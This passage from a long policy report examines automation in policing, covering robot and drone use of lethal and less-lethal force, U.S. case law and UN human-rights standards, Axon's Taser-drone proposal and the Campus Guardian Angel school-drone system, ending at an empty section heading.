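Once a person has stopped, the police still have to search and restrain them, deal with any injuries, explain their rights before questioning, take them to a station or jail, and record the arrest. In Lubbock and Sacramento, people did every one of these tasks that the reports describe.

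| Task | What it involves | Nearest machine substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Finding and removing weapons and evidence | Scanners can find some hidden objects but can't empty a pocket |
| Handcuffing | Bringing together the wrists of someone who may resist | None in police use, it seems |
| Medical care | Noticing illness or injury and treating it | Cameras can show whether someone is breathing; people give the treatment |
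| Explanation of rights | Stating the rights and checking that the person understands them | A recording can state them in many languages |
| Transport | Moving the person securely and watching them on the way | A self-driving car can do the driving |
| Booking | Confirming identity, recording the charge and storing belongings | Scanners can read fingerprints and faces |

Booking is the easiest of these to automate because much of it is collecting data. The scanner in Miami-Dade's driverless patrol car can help identify a person, but it doesn't check whether the charge is right or detect that the person seems confused.

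A recording could recite a person's rights more reliably than a tired officer could. But if the person agrees to talk, prosecutors may later have to show that he understood what he was giving up. The Sacramento man could probably have heard a recording after he woke up, but it is doubtful that he could have understood it, and a nod would not have proved that he did.

Driving is the only part of transporting a prisoner that a machine can really take over. Companies already run self-driving taxis, but their passengers get in willingly and can get out. A prisoner may bang his head against the window, swallow drugs to hide them or stop breathing. A camera could alert a remote operator, who would have to decide whether to send the car to a hospital, but nobody in the car could give first aid.

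Searching and handcuffing are the main obstacle to arresting someone with no officer present. Both require close contact with a person who may be frightened or violent, and a small mistake can break a wrist or leave a knife undetected. They also generally come before transport and fingerprinting, so the self-driving car and the fingerprint scanner are of little use until an officer has done both.

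In *Automated Policing*, Joh notes that people rarely think of police work as a candidate for automation, because they believe it requires social skills and the ability to adapt to complex situations. She replies that this belief rests on one particular vision of policing. Her reply is persuasive about surveillance and traffic enforcement, where much of the work is already data collection, but less so about custody.

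A cooperative suspect would be much easier to detain with no officer present. He could get into a driverless car when instructed, let the doors lock, and put his fingers on a scanner on arrival. The police would still be relying on him to be unarmed, and a suspect that cooperative might come to the station if they telephoned and asked him to.

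## Lethal force by police robots

Police in Lubbock and Sacramento used remote-controlled machines to help capture armed men alive, but police in Dallas used one to kill a man in 2016. People made every decision in the Dallas case, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if a machine chose its own target. But it does raise the question of what can justify killing someone when police confront him with a machine instead of an officer whose life would be at risk.

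### Dallas and San Francisco

On July 7, 2016, a gunman named Micah Johnson killed five police officers at a protest march in downtown Dallas. Officers cornered him in a college building, where he exchanged fire with them, and negotiators spent about two hours trying to talk him out. He claimed to have planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, wanted to end the standoff without sending anyone down the corridor toward Johnson. His officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, and an operator steered it near Johnson. The police then set off the explosive, which killed him.

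People, not the robot, chose Johnson as the target, judged him to be dangerous and triggered the bomb. Commanders concluded that talking had failed, the tactical team proposed the bomb, Brown approved it, and officers carried out the plan by remote control. Brown said afterwards that he would do the same again, and in 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

Six years after the killing, San Francisco considered allowing this use of force in advance. A California law requires local elected officials to approve a written policy for a police department's military equipment, which includes some robots. One member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed a sentence prohibiting the use of robots as force against any person, but the police replaced it with one that allowed officers to kill with robots. On November 29, 2022, the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. Police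 could use a robot as deadly force if lives were at imminent risk and other means would not stop the threat, and only a few senior commanders could authorize it. The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in with an explosive.

A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. People would have controlled the robots, although headlines about "killer robots" suggested that the city had nearly approved autonomous weapons. The dispute was over whether police should kill by remote control at all. State legislators have also taken up that question in bills on armed robots.

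### The constitutional test for deadly force

When police kill someone on purpose, they seize that person under the Fourth Amendment, so a court has to decide whether the killing was reasonable. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot a 15-year-old in the back of the head as the boy climbed a fence after a burglary, even though the officer was reasonably sure he was unarmed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if he would otherwise escape and they have probable cause to believe that he might well kill or seriously injure someone.

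*Graham v. Connor* (1989) applied the test of reasonableness to all force during a stop or arrest. A diabetic man in North Carolina had gone into a shop for orange juice, seen a long line and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious, and police stopped the man and injured him while holding him. Under *Graham*, a court considers how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person was an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. It takes the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene and allows for split-second decisions.

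In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a court judging police use of force must consider the events that led up to it, such as the reason for a traffic stop, because the same movement can look threatening or harmless depending on what preceded it. An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill and two seconds later fired into the car, although he could not see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, during which an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

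None of these rulings expressly requires a human to pull the trigger. The test is objective, like the one for probable cause, so a machine's lack of motives does not obviously prevent a court from applying it. A police department could argue that a court should ask whether a reasonable officer who knew the facts recorded by the machine's sensors would have fired.

The weakness of this argument is that the justices assumed an officer would be there. Under *Garner*, the officer must have probable cause to believe that the suspect is dangerous. In *Barnes*, the relevant facts are those "then known to the officer". Dallas fits this assumption because Brown and his team knew whom they were killing and why. With a fully automated weapon, there might be nobody who knew anything about the suspect when it fired. To apply these tests, a court would then have to imagine an officer in the machine's place.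 It might do that, or it might hold that a killing is unreasonable in itself if no person has considered the suspect's case. No court seems to have decided the question.

### When no officer is in danger

If a robot, not an officer, had been clinging to Barnes's car as he drove away from the stop for a toll violation, he might have wrecked the robot, but nobody would have had reason to fear for their life unless his driving endangered other people. Without that danger, the police could not lawfully have killed him under *Garner* to save the robot or to stop him from leaving.

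Danger to other people can still justify deadly force. In *Barnes*, the Court discussed *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which a driver fled from as many as six police cars, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour. He hit one of them and was still trying to get away when an officer shot him. The Court found the shooting justified because a reasonable officer would have expected him to endanger others again. Sending a machine weakens the case for self-defense, but a remote operator could rely on the same reasoning as in *Plumhoff* because the danger to other drivers does not depend on where the operator sits.

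It should also make courts less lenient toward mistakes. *Graham* allows for split-second decisions because officers often can't control the pace of events, but the Dallas police had time to design a weapon. A remote operator might instead ask for leniency because a camera gives a narrow and sometimes blurred view, but an operator who can't see properly and is in no danger has a good reason to wait.

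American law doesn't clearly require police to wait. Lower courts have generally held that police need not choose the least harmful option, as long as the one they choose is reasonable. Johnson had just killed five officers, was still armed and claimed to have planted bombs. A court would probably have found using the explosive reasonable, even though a robot can carry tear gas instead, as a police robot in Lubbock did eight years later.

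The justices in *Barnes* also left open how a court should treat a danger that the police helped to create. If the sight of an armed robot frightens a man into reaching for his gun, the police may claim that he became a threat to the officers behind the robot. His family may answer that he would have stayed where he was if the police had not sent it.

### Force set in advance

With a fully automated weapon, somebody decides to use force before knowing who will be hurt. Courts have dealt with this problem in cases about spring guns, firearms rigged to fire when an intruder opens a door. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple who were tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse had aimed a shotgun at a bedroom door and run a wire from the trigger to the doorknob. The shot severely wounded Marvin Katko in the leg when he came to steal old bottles and jars. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld a jury's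 award of $30,000 in damages. Because the owners could not lawfully have shot him to protect the bottles if they had been there, they could not lawfully use a device to do it.

If courts applied this rule to police, a robot could shoot only where an officer who was present could have done so. Good intentions when programming it would not be enough. An engineer may reasonably expect anyone who points a gun-shaped object at the robot to be dangerous, but if the object is an umbrella, the department has taken the same risk as the farmhouse owners.

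California's highest court went further in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a criminal case against a man who had rigged a pistol behind his garage door. The pistol shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. The court would not excuse the owner merely because he might have had a right to shoot had he been home. A person who is present may realize that deadly force is unnecessary, but a trap fires anyway and may hit a child or a firefighter.

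Both cases concern private owners, so neither binds a court that is judging the police. A robot with a camera could also tell a firefighter from a burglar more often than a wire could. But better recognition only partly answers the California court's objection, because the robot would also have to detect that a burglar had put his hands up, and stop.

### The human rights standard

International standards are stricter than American law about timing. Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on unlawful killings, set them out in an April 2014 report. They come partly from the right to life, which binding treaties protect, and partly from the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which are not a treaty. Police may use lethal force only to save someone from death or serious injury, and only after trying persuasion and warnings if possible. The threat must also be imminent,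 which Heyns described as "a matter of seconds, not hours".

Heyns distinguished necessity from proportionality. Necessity limits police to the least force that will work, while proportionality sets a maximum that they may not exceed even if nothing less will work. If police could stop a fleeing thief who threatens nobody only by shooting him, shooting would be necessary to catch him but disproportionate, so they would have to let him escape.

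The Dallas killing is much harder to defend by this standard than under *Garner*. Heyns counted bombs as intentionally lethal weapons, which police may use only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Johnson could have killed anyone who came down the corridor, but the police controlled whether anyone did. Their best argument was that he claimed to have planted bombs, so he might have been able to kill people elsewhere without leaving the room.

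Poor planning can also violate the right to life. Heyns cited *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which soldiers had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held that poor control and organization of the operation had violated the right to life, though it did not fault the soldiers for firing. A department that sends out a robot that can only kill could be at fault in the same way, even if the operator has no better option by the time they fire.

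Police also have to keep reassessing the situation, because force must be a last resort. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) stresses this duty. For example, an officer may be justified in aiming at a man holding a gun but not in firing a second later, after the man has dropped it.

### Why policing may be a harder case than war

Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of the side they belong to, even if those fighters pose no immediate threat. Police have no enemies in that sense, and in a second United Nations report in 2014, Heyns argued that they therefore have a much stronger duty to consider each person's circumstances, including what that person intends. Recognizing a tank is part of what the law of war requires of a machine, but a police robot that recognized a knife would still have to determine whether the man holding it meant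 to attack somebody, harm himself or put it down.

Heyns added that unmanned systems generally can't capture anyone, so they can only use force. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as saying that remote-controlled systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need.

The point about capture has weakened slightly, since a robot in Lubbock pinned a man down until officers reached him. The point about individual judgment is stronger, but it shows only that a police machine would have to meet a higher standard than a military one, not that no machine ever could. Writing about armed conflict, Heyns (2017) also argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, even where human rights might seem to favor it. That argument does not depend on how well machines perform.

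Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a machine may misread tone of voice and facial expression, which officers partly rely on to judge whether someone is dangerous. People who are afraid of a robot may also act in ways that its software classes as threatening. Officers can often end a standoff by talking, and Human Rights Watch sees little prospect at present of a machine doing this as well as a person.

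The weakest part of the argument is its broader prediction that software will probably never judge people as well as humans do. Software can already hold a conversation, and officers misread people too. The group acknowledges that human police violate the same rights, "sometimes egregiously".

Amnesty International's version is harder to answer because it applies even to capable machines. If engineers fix a machine's responses in advance, it can't reassess a changing situation as an officer must. If they let it adapt to subtle changes in behavior, nobody can reliably predict what it will do, and it is no longer under meaningful human control. This dilemma is real, but perhaps doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Officers are also unpredictable, and departments deal with that through training, supervision and dismissal. Whether testing could deal with an armed machine's unpredictability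 is partly an empirical question, but the only fully realistic test would be on members of the public.

The objection about dignity is that a machine can't understand what a life is worth and reduces the person to data. Heyns gave the example of unmanned systems used against striking mine workers, which he thought people could easily see as less than human treatment, even if the weapons were less-lethal. But in 2012 South African police officers killed 34 striking miners at Marikana, and it is hard to see how it was better for the miners that people fired the shots. A defender of Heyns could answer that each officer could have refused to fire. That is a good reason to want people involved, but it belongs to the argument about judgment. The objection about dignity then depends on the belief that being killed when nobody has decided you should die is a separate wrong, and no accuracy test could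 settle whether it is.

Amnesty International warns of an "accountability vacuum", because human rights law binds states and individuals, not machines. Under the Basic Principles, commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known that their officers were using unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it. That rule is hard to apply if nobody could have predicted what the machine did. No such vacuum arose in Dallas, because Brown had approved the bomb and publicly defended the decision.

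Amnesty International wants a treaty that prohibits weapons triggered by the presence of people, which would rule out autonomous weapons in policing. Its definition covers any weapon that applies force because of what a sensor detects, without an immediate human command. This would include a spring gun, or a drone that fired pepper spray or electroshock darts by itself. It would not include the Dallas robot, which a person controlled remotely, so even this broad ban would leave killing by remote control to other laws.

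### Whether robots would make police more or less violent

The best argument for sending robots is that officers sometimes kill out of fear, and some of the people they kill were only holding a phone. A robot can let a suspect shoot first, and it can wait outside a door all night without getting tired or angry. Human Rights Watch concedes that machines would not respond to threats in fear or anger, but adds that they would also lack people's natural reluctance to hurt one another.

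Existing standards partly support this argument. The Basic Principles encourage governments to give officers protective equipment to reduce their need for weapons, and a robot that goes to the door in an officer's place reduces that need more than a shield does. In 2016, Joh thought robots might reduce injuries to suspects as well as officers, but she wanted rules, possibly including bans on some uses, in place before police robots became common.

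This is a persuasive argument, but mostly for unarmed robots. If the police can let a suspect shoot the robot, it doesn't need to shoot back. A gun on the robot is useful mainly when someone else is about to die, such as a hostage or a child in a school with a gunman, and in those cases the police can't wait. Supporters of armed robots therefore have to argue that a robot would reach the gunman sooner or shoot more accurately than an officer. Even if that were true, an operator could give the order to fire, unless the connection failed or people would die because of the delay. Such emergencies are rare, and a department that bought an armed robot for them would have it available for every other standoff.

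Critics of remote force worry about that availability. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects writings by UN Special Rapporteurs, includes a 2010 warning from Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor. Because drones let a state kill without risking its own forces, he expected commanders to be tempted to stretch the legal limits on whom they may kill. He also feared that operators who see the battlefield only on a screen could develop a "Playstation" mentality. Heyns later added that when a state suffers few casualties, its public may do less to restrain it.

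Alston and Heyns were writing mainly about military drones, and their warnings rest on reasoning about incentives rather than on data. Alston accepted that drones' better surveillance might prevent some civilian deaths. Police also have different incentives from the military because they act in their own cities, where neighbors film them and families can sue. But a police chief who loses an officer has to face the officer's family, so the temptation to send a machine may be at least as strong.

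The evidence from policing is thin and mixed. Dallas police turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon within hours, and San Francisco's police later sought permission to do something similar. Such robots are common, yet American police do not seem to have killed anyone else this way in the ten years after Dallas. In Lubbock and Sacramento the machines may well have saved the suspects' lives, but police are more likely to publicize cases that end that way.

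To learn whether police use force more readily when they can do so remotely, researchers would need records of all standoffs, including those in which police had a robot but did not deploy it. They could then compare how often police used force in similarly dangerous standoffs with and without a robot. No such comparison seems to exist, so the worry remains plausible but unproven.

### The United Nations talks

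No treaty on autonomous weapons existed at the end of 2026. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether to make them legally binding.

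The countries in the convention met in Geneva that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

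CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules and that Israel was among the opponents. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, had backed a call for negotiations.

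Even a binding agreement might not apply to police. The convention covers armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. States could give a new protocol a wider scope, but press accounts of the November decision mention no plan to include policing. A military ban would not automatically extend to police, either. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control.

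This is a serious gap, because Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* finds that the law of war is never the only law that applies to autonomous weapons, and often not the main one. In 2014, Heyns asked for a single approach to war and policing that would also cover less-lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International want the treaty to take this approach.

The existing text closest to a ban in policing is about protests. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if those weapons can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. The committee's interpretations are authoritative but not binding in themselves. For other police work, including ordinary arrests, its 2019 comment on the right to life is less absolute.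 It advises states not to develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, in war or in peace, unless they have established that such use respects the right to life.

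## Less-lethal force by drones and robots

Automation is likely to reach less-lethal force, such as electroshock, pepper gel and physical impact, before it reaches shooting. A person whom a machine wrongly sprays with pepper gel usually recovers, so the mistake seems minor, and a department may tolerate more of them. In the United States, the weapons maker Axon has proposed a drone that fires Tasers, and a high school in Florida has installed drones that can spray a gunman or fly into him. A person gives the command in both designs, but the promised speed leaves that person little time to think.

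### Why the threshold may fall

Someone deciding whether to use force can compare the harm it would prevent if the suspicion is right with the harm it would do if the suspicion is wrong. On this reasoning, force is worth using only if

*p × b > (1 − p) × h*

where *p* is the chance that the suspicion is right, *b* is the harm that force would then prevent, and *h* is the harm to an innocent person if it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 10, that shooting an innocent person does 990 units of harm, and that shocking one does 10. The operator must then be 99% sure before shooting but only 50% sure before using the shock. Software that is right about six people in ten would be unthinkable as a guide for a gun, yet it would pass this test for a Taser.

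The rule applies to one decision at a time, so it does not account for total harm. If a department shocks 200 innocent people for each innocent person it would otherwise have shot, it does about twice as much harm to innocent people as before. The rule also leaves out the pain of guilty people whom officers could have arrested without force.

Studies of handheld Tasers offer some evidence on whether police use force more readily when it seems safer. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that only three of the studies in a review funded by Axon gave much evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and firearm use did not fall, although use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but more aggressive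 officers may have signed up for Taser training first. Las Vegas officers used Tasers in place of heavier force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

The two studies of real police work both suggest more force, though neither is conclusive and neither involved drones. Distance could reduce or increase the use of force. An operator who can't be hurt can wait, but also has less reason to avoid a confrontation. In Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, Jay Stanley of the ACLU expects police to overuse armed drones as they have overused Tasers. He says Tasers often became an additional tool instead of a replacement for guns.

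### How the weapons work from a moving drone

A typical Taser uses compressed nitrogen to fire barbed darts on thin wires. Current passes through the body between two darts and makes the muscles contract, so the person usually falls. The Taser 7 has a range of 25 feet, but officers generally need to be closer to hit reliably.

A drone would have to hold almost still to hit someone with wired stun darts. A dart flying at 200 feet per second takes a tenth of a second to reach someone 20 feet away. If the drone is drifting sideways at 10 feet per second, the dart drifts with it and lands about a foot off target. After a hit, the drone has to stay close enough not to break the wires. Body armor can stop the darts. Someone who falls may hit their head with nobody nearby to help.

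Pepper gel is a sticky form of pepper spray. It drifts less than a mist, so it should affect fewer bystanders, but it has to land near the eyes to work well. The drone's rotors also stir the air between the nozzle and the target. Even a direct hit doesn't disarm someone holding a gun.

Impact is the simplest method, because the drone itself is the weapon. One school drone weighs 2.5 pounds, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). At 60 miles per hour, it would have about 410 joules of energy, roughly three and a half times as much as a baseball pitched at 90. The Washington Times (2025) gave the weight as 4 to 6 pounds, which would about double the energy. Justin Marston, chief executive of Campus Guardian Angel, which operates the drones, told The Colorado Sun that a person hit by one would be in extreme pain but "probably" would not die. He told Texas senators that the company would send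 repeated waves until the attacker was incapacitated or police arrived, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention*. A person may well survive one hit, but that gives less assurance about the effect of several hits, or of a hit on a child.

Aiming software could make a moving drone more accurate. Axon's engineers were developing targeting algorithms when the company announced its drone, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022). Such software would probably resemble the trackers that follow cars, but it would also have to estimate the distance to the person the operator selects and aim where that person will be when the darts arrive.

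The operator then fires. A human is in the loop but controls only the timing, because the software sets the point of impact. If two people cross paths in a crowded corridor, the tracker may switch to the wrong person just before the operator presses the button.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, imagined an even faster sequence in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* describes the book's fictional daycare shooting, in which one algorithm detects gunfire and releases a drone, a second scans for muzzle flashes, and police fire the Taser remotely. This could all happen within two seconds of the first shot. The officer would have only part of that time to decide, and could do little more than accept what the software had found.

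### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021, Axon told its AI Ethics Board that it planned a Taser module called ION for drones and robots. The board, an independent group of academics, lawyers and activists that advised the company, spent more than a year on the proposal. It considered only the use its members found most persuasive, in which police can't safely get within Taser range of an armed person and might otherwise shoot them.

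The members designed a trial with strict conditions before voting on whether it should go ahead. The most important for automation were these:

- A person must decide on each use of the weapon. An operator may not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor confirms that firing would comply with the law and the department's policy.
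- The operator must be at the scene and, unless it is too dangerous, must be able to see both the drone and the suspect directly.
- Independent experts must audit any AI that helps to aim, and publish the results.
- Elected legislators must authorize the drone, and police must publish a report after each use.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming that Axon would meet every condition. The four in favor thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work in real police departments. The country has some 18,000 departments, which vary widely in quality, and officers already misuse Tasers despite written policies. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers fired by one department find work at another.

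The majority's argument is strong because it holds even if the machine works as designed, since a lock that opens when a supervisor approves is only as reliable as the supervisor's judgment. But the same argument would count against almost any new police weapon, including some that might save lives, and the four dissenters could fairly answer that a small trial was the way to find out whether this one would.

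Less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon was developing the drone anyway, for a purpose the board had never evaluated. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, and Smith proposed installing Taser drones in schools. A remote operator would fly the drone, and under Axon's principles for the project, people were accountable for decisions to use force. The drone might carry up to four darts and a loudspeaker, and the operator could ram the attacker with the drone if the darts failed, according to Fortune (2022).

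Nine of the board's twelve members, including Jennifer Lynch of EFF, resigned within days, and Axon then paused the project. In their report the following January, the former members objected that mass shooters often wear body armor and that closed doors would block a drone. Axon had proposed cutting an opening in each door. The former members also feared that schools would use the cameras meant to guide the drone for everyday discipline. They thought this would fall hardest on Black students, who are four times more likely to attend a heavily monitored school.

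Axon remained interested in a Taser drone after the pause. In 2023 the company called less-lethal robots an "early concept" and bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. A shareholder proposal to abandon the drone won 13.67% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network. Axon began offering Sky-Hero's robots to American public safety agencies in April 2025 (McNabb, 2025, *Axon Brings Sky-Hero Tactical Robotics Suite to U.S. Public Safety Agencies*). It does not seem to have brought a Taser drone to market.

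Axon has estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone in 57% of fatal police shootings. It put the figure at about 40% for a better handheld Taser alone and up to 72% for the two together. By these estimates, drones would add at most about 32 percentage points to what a better handheld Taser could achieve. Axon did not share the analysis with The Markup, so outsiders can't check how it decided that a drone would have arrived in time and worked.

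### Campus Guardian Angel

Campus Guardian Angel, a system from the Texas company Mithril Defense, also uses drones against school shooters, but without the Taser. The drones are kept in boxes inside schools. When a teacher presses a panic button, a team in Austin sees the school's camera feeds laid over a three-dimensional model of the building. One member tracks the attacker, another selects the best camera views, and others talk to teachers and police. Pilots, some of them former drone racers, fly the drones under a tactical commander, who typically has hostage-rescue experience. The drones can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram the attacker if those fail.

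The company aims to respond within 5 seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Deltona High School in Florida, the first to try the system, planned for 39 drones. A company representative told LaGrone, in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*, that the initial aim was to protect only a few strategic locations, such as the cafeteria and gym.

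Progress elsewhere has been slower than the publicity suggested. In July 2026, CBS News reported in *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* that schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia would start the new academic year with drones. According to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026), the drones were not yet operational in at least five schools by mid-October, and nobody had used them in a real shooting. The three time targets have therefore not been tested under those conditions.

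### A private employee in the loop

People outside the police control these drones, and accounts of who may authorize force have changed. In November 2025, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorize it. In August 2026, The Colorado Sun described the Austin command center making "second-by-second decisions" about spraying or ramming an attacker. By October, Roebuck reports, Marston's position was that operators will ask police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency.

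Marston has a reasonable case. If a gunman is firing at students, some could die before an officer answers, and American law generally lets private people use reasonable force to defend others. But the company built the drones for emergencies, so the exception covers almost every situation in which anyone would use them. The same employee also decides whether the situation is an emergency, so asking the police for permission mainly keeps them informed.

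The conditions that Axon's former advisers set are a useful comparison, although they wrote them for police and not for schools.

| Condition | Campus Guardian Angel |
| --- | --- |
| A person decides on each use of force | Yes, in Austin |
| A supervisor confirms each use before the weapon can fire | A tactical commander directs the team, but it won't wait for police in an emergency |
| The operator is at the scene | No; the operator may be more than 1,000 miles away |
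| Elected legislators authorize the drones | Legislators in Florida and Georgia have funded trials |

The commander may have more relevant experience than a school's own officer, and the team has more camera views but much less time. The company checks for false alarms partly by listening to the person who raised the alert. Its tactical operations director told The Colorado Sun that a caller who is "frantic and screaming" strongly suggests a real attack. If the caller sounds casual, the team asks the school's officer to investigate. This should catch a button pressed by accident, but a teacher who mistakes a toy gun for a real one will sound just as frightened as one who has seen a real gun. The team can hardly send an officer to check first and still reach the attacker in 15 seconds.

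A stricter rule could still allow a fast response. The company could require the commander to see a gun on camera and match the person holding it to a witness's description before anyone uses gel or impact. Sirens, lights and video could start immediately, since a mistake with those does far less harm.

### Would the drones stop a shooter?

The supporters' case rests on response time. Marston told Central Florida Public Media (*Drones vs. active shooter*, 2026) that most mass shootings end within two minutes, while help takes three to eight minutes to arrive. If so, a drone could save lives just by distracting the gunman for a minute. A drone can also enter a room before an officer risks doing so. Deltona's school deputy expects the drones to help him find an attacker sooner. This is perhaps the most believable benefit, and it doesn't require the drones to use force.

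Marguerite Roza, who studies school finance, put the price of the drones at about $20 per student per year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. Schools would save the difference only if drones replaced officers. A Texas bill would have allowed this, according to DroneLife, but Marston says schools still need officers too.

Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, thinks the plan misjudges how shootings unfold. He told Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, that gunmen move quickly and several teachers may press their buttons at once, so the team may send drones to a place the gunman has left. At 50 miles per hour, a drone covers more than 700 feet in ten seconds, so finding the right place will probably take longer than flying there. Closed doors are another obstacle, and the gunman in Uvalde was in a classroom behind one. A person has to open them, although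 the drones carry lances that can break some windows.

Kenneth Trump, who runs a school security consulting firm, and Chris Curran, an education researcher at the University of Florida, warn that operators could attack the wrong person. Demonstrations use a dummy standing alone, but a real corridor may be full of running students. Florida schools such as Deltona may also have armed guardians, and a guardian running toward the shots with a gun could look much like the attacker. Marston replies that people fly every drone and that an experienced commander can tell who is about to shoot. Experience helps, but even an experienced commander may have only a blurred picture and not know who works at the school.

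Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms in a crisis, accepts that any distraction is better than none but says a killer can keep shooting despite it. Sirens and lights made no significant difference in the virtual-reality experiment with a simulated school shooter. Pepper gel and impact may work better, but they are also the most dangerous to anyone the team has misidentified.

School shootings are rare, so false alarms deserve as much attention as real attacks. Education Week counted 13 shootings with injuries or deaths by late May 2026, in a country with roughly 100,000 public schools. Most emergency alerts at any one school will probably be false, as most stolen-car alerts can be when stolen cars are rare. Trump adds that simpler failures, such as propped-open doors, are among the biggest weaknesses. Marston compares his drones to sprinklers, which schools install in addition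 to holding fire drills, but sprinklers have a long record in real fires and are unlikely to injure anyone if they go off by mistake.

Charles Branas, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thinks researchers could test whether the drones are effective but need funding to do it. Curran hopes to collect data on what teachers and students think of the drones, which would be useful but would not show whether the drones work. Unannounced exercises with crowded corridors, armed role-players and some false alarms could measure how often the team reaches the right person in time and how often it chooses the wrong one.

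If such exercises showed that people in Austin were the slowest part of the system, the company would have a reason to let software find the target or even launch the attack. One reader commenting on Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shootings?* prefers AI-controlled drones because they might be faster and more precise. The comment is not evidence that they would be, but the argument follows naturally from a promise to reach someone in 15 seconds.

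### Rules for less-lethal drones

Federal law prohibits people from flying drones armed with a "dangerous weapon" without FAA permission. The term covers things readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so whether a Taser or a drone built to ram people counts is debatable. An amendment proposed by Representative Troy Nehls of Texas would have reaffirmed the ban and created a research program on "non-lethal de-escalation" drones for police.

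More recent bills would have the FAA run a trial of such drones in emergencies like active shootings. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) promoted the Senate version as a way to protect officers without deadly force. According to BillTrack50, the House version, H.R. 3598, would ban lethal weapons and allow equipment such as sirens, speakers, cameras and strobe lights. That list is sensible for a first trial because it leaves out the devices that do the most harm when an operator targets the wrong person. Neither bill seems to have become law.

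The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons advises police to fire impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets, generally only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent person, and only to deal with an imminent threat of injury. Like a rubber bullet, a drone can fracture a person's skull if it hits them in the head. A pilot flying a drone down a corridor at 60 miles per hour after a running person would struggle to follow the UN's advice.

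The UN Human Rights Committee's rule against fully autonomous weapons at protests applies to weapons that can use lethal force. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a drone that used only pepper gel. Tasers occasionally kill people, so police could not safely assume that an automated Taser would be exempt.

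## When human control is meaningful and whether reviewers catch errors

Police departments and drone companies usually answer worries about automation by promising that a person will stay in control. That promise covers both a detective who spends a week checking a face match and a commander who has a few seconds to decide whether a school drone should ram someone. The detective is much more likely to notice if the software has picked out the wrong person.

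### A phrase from the weapons debate

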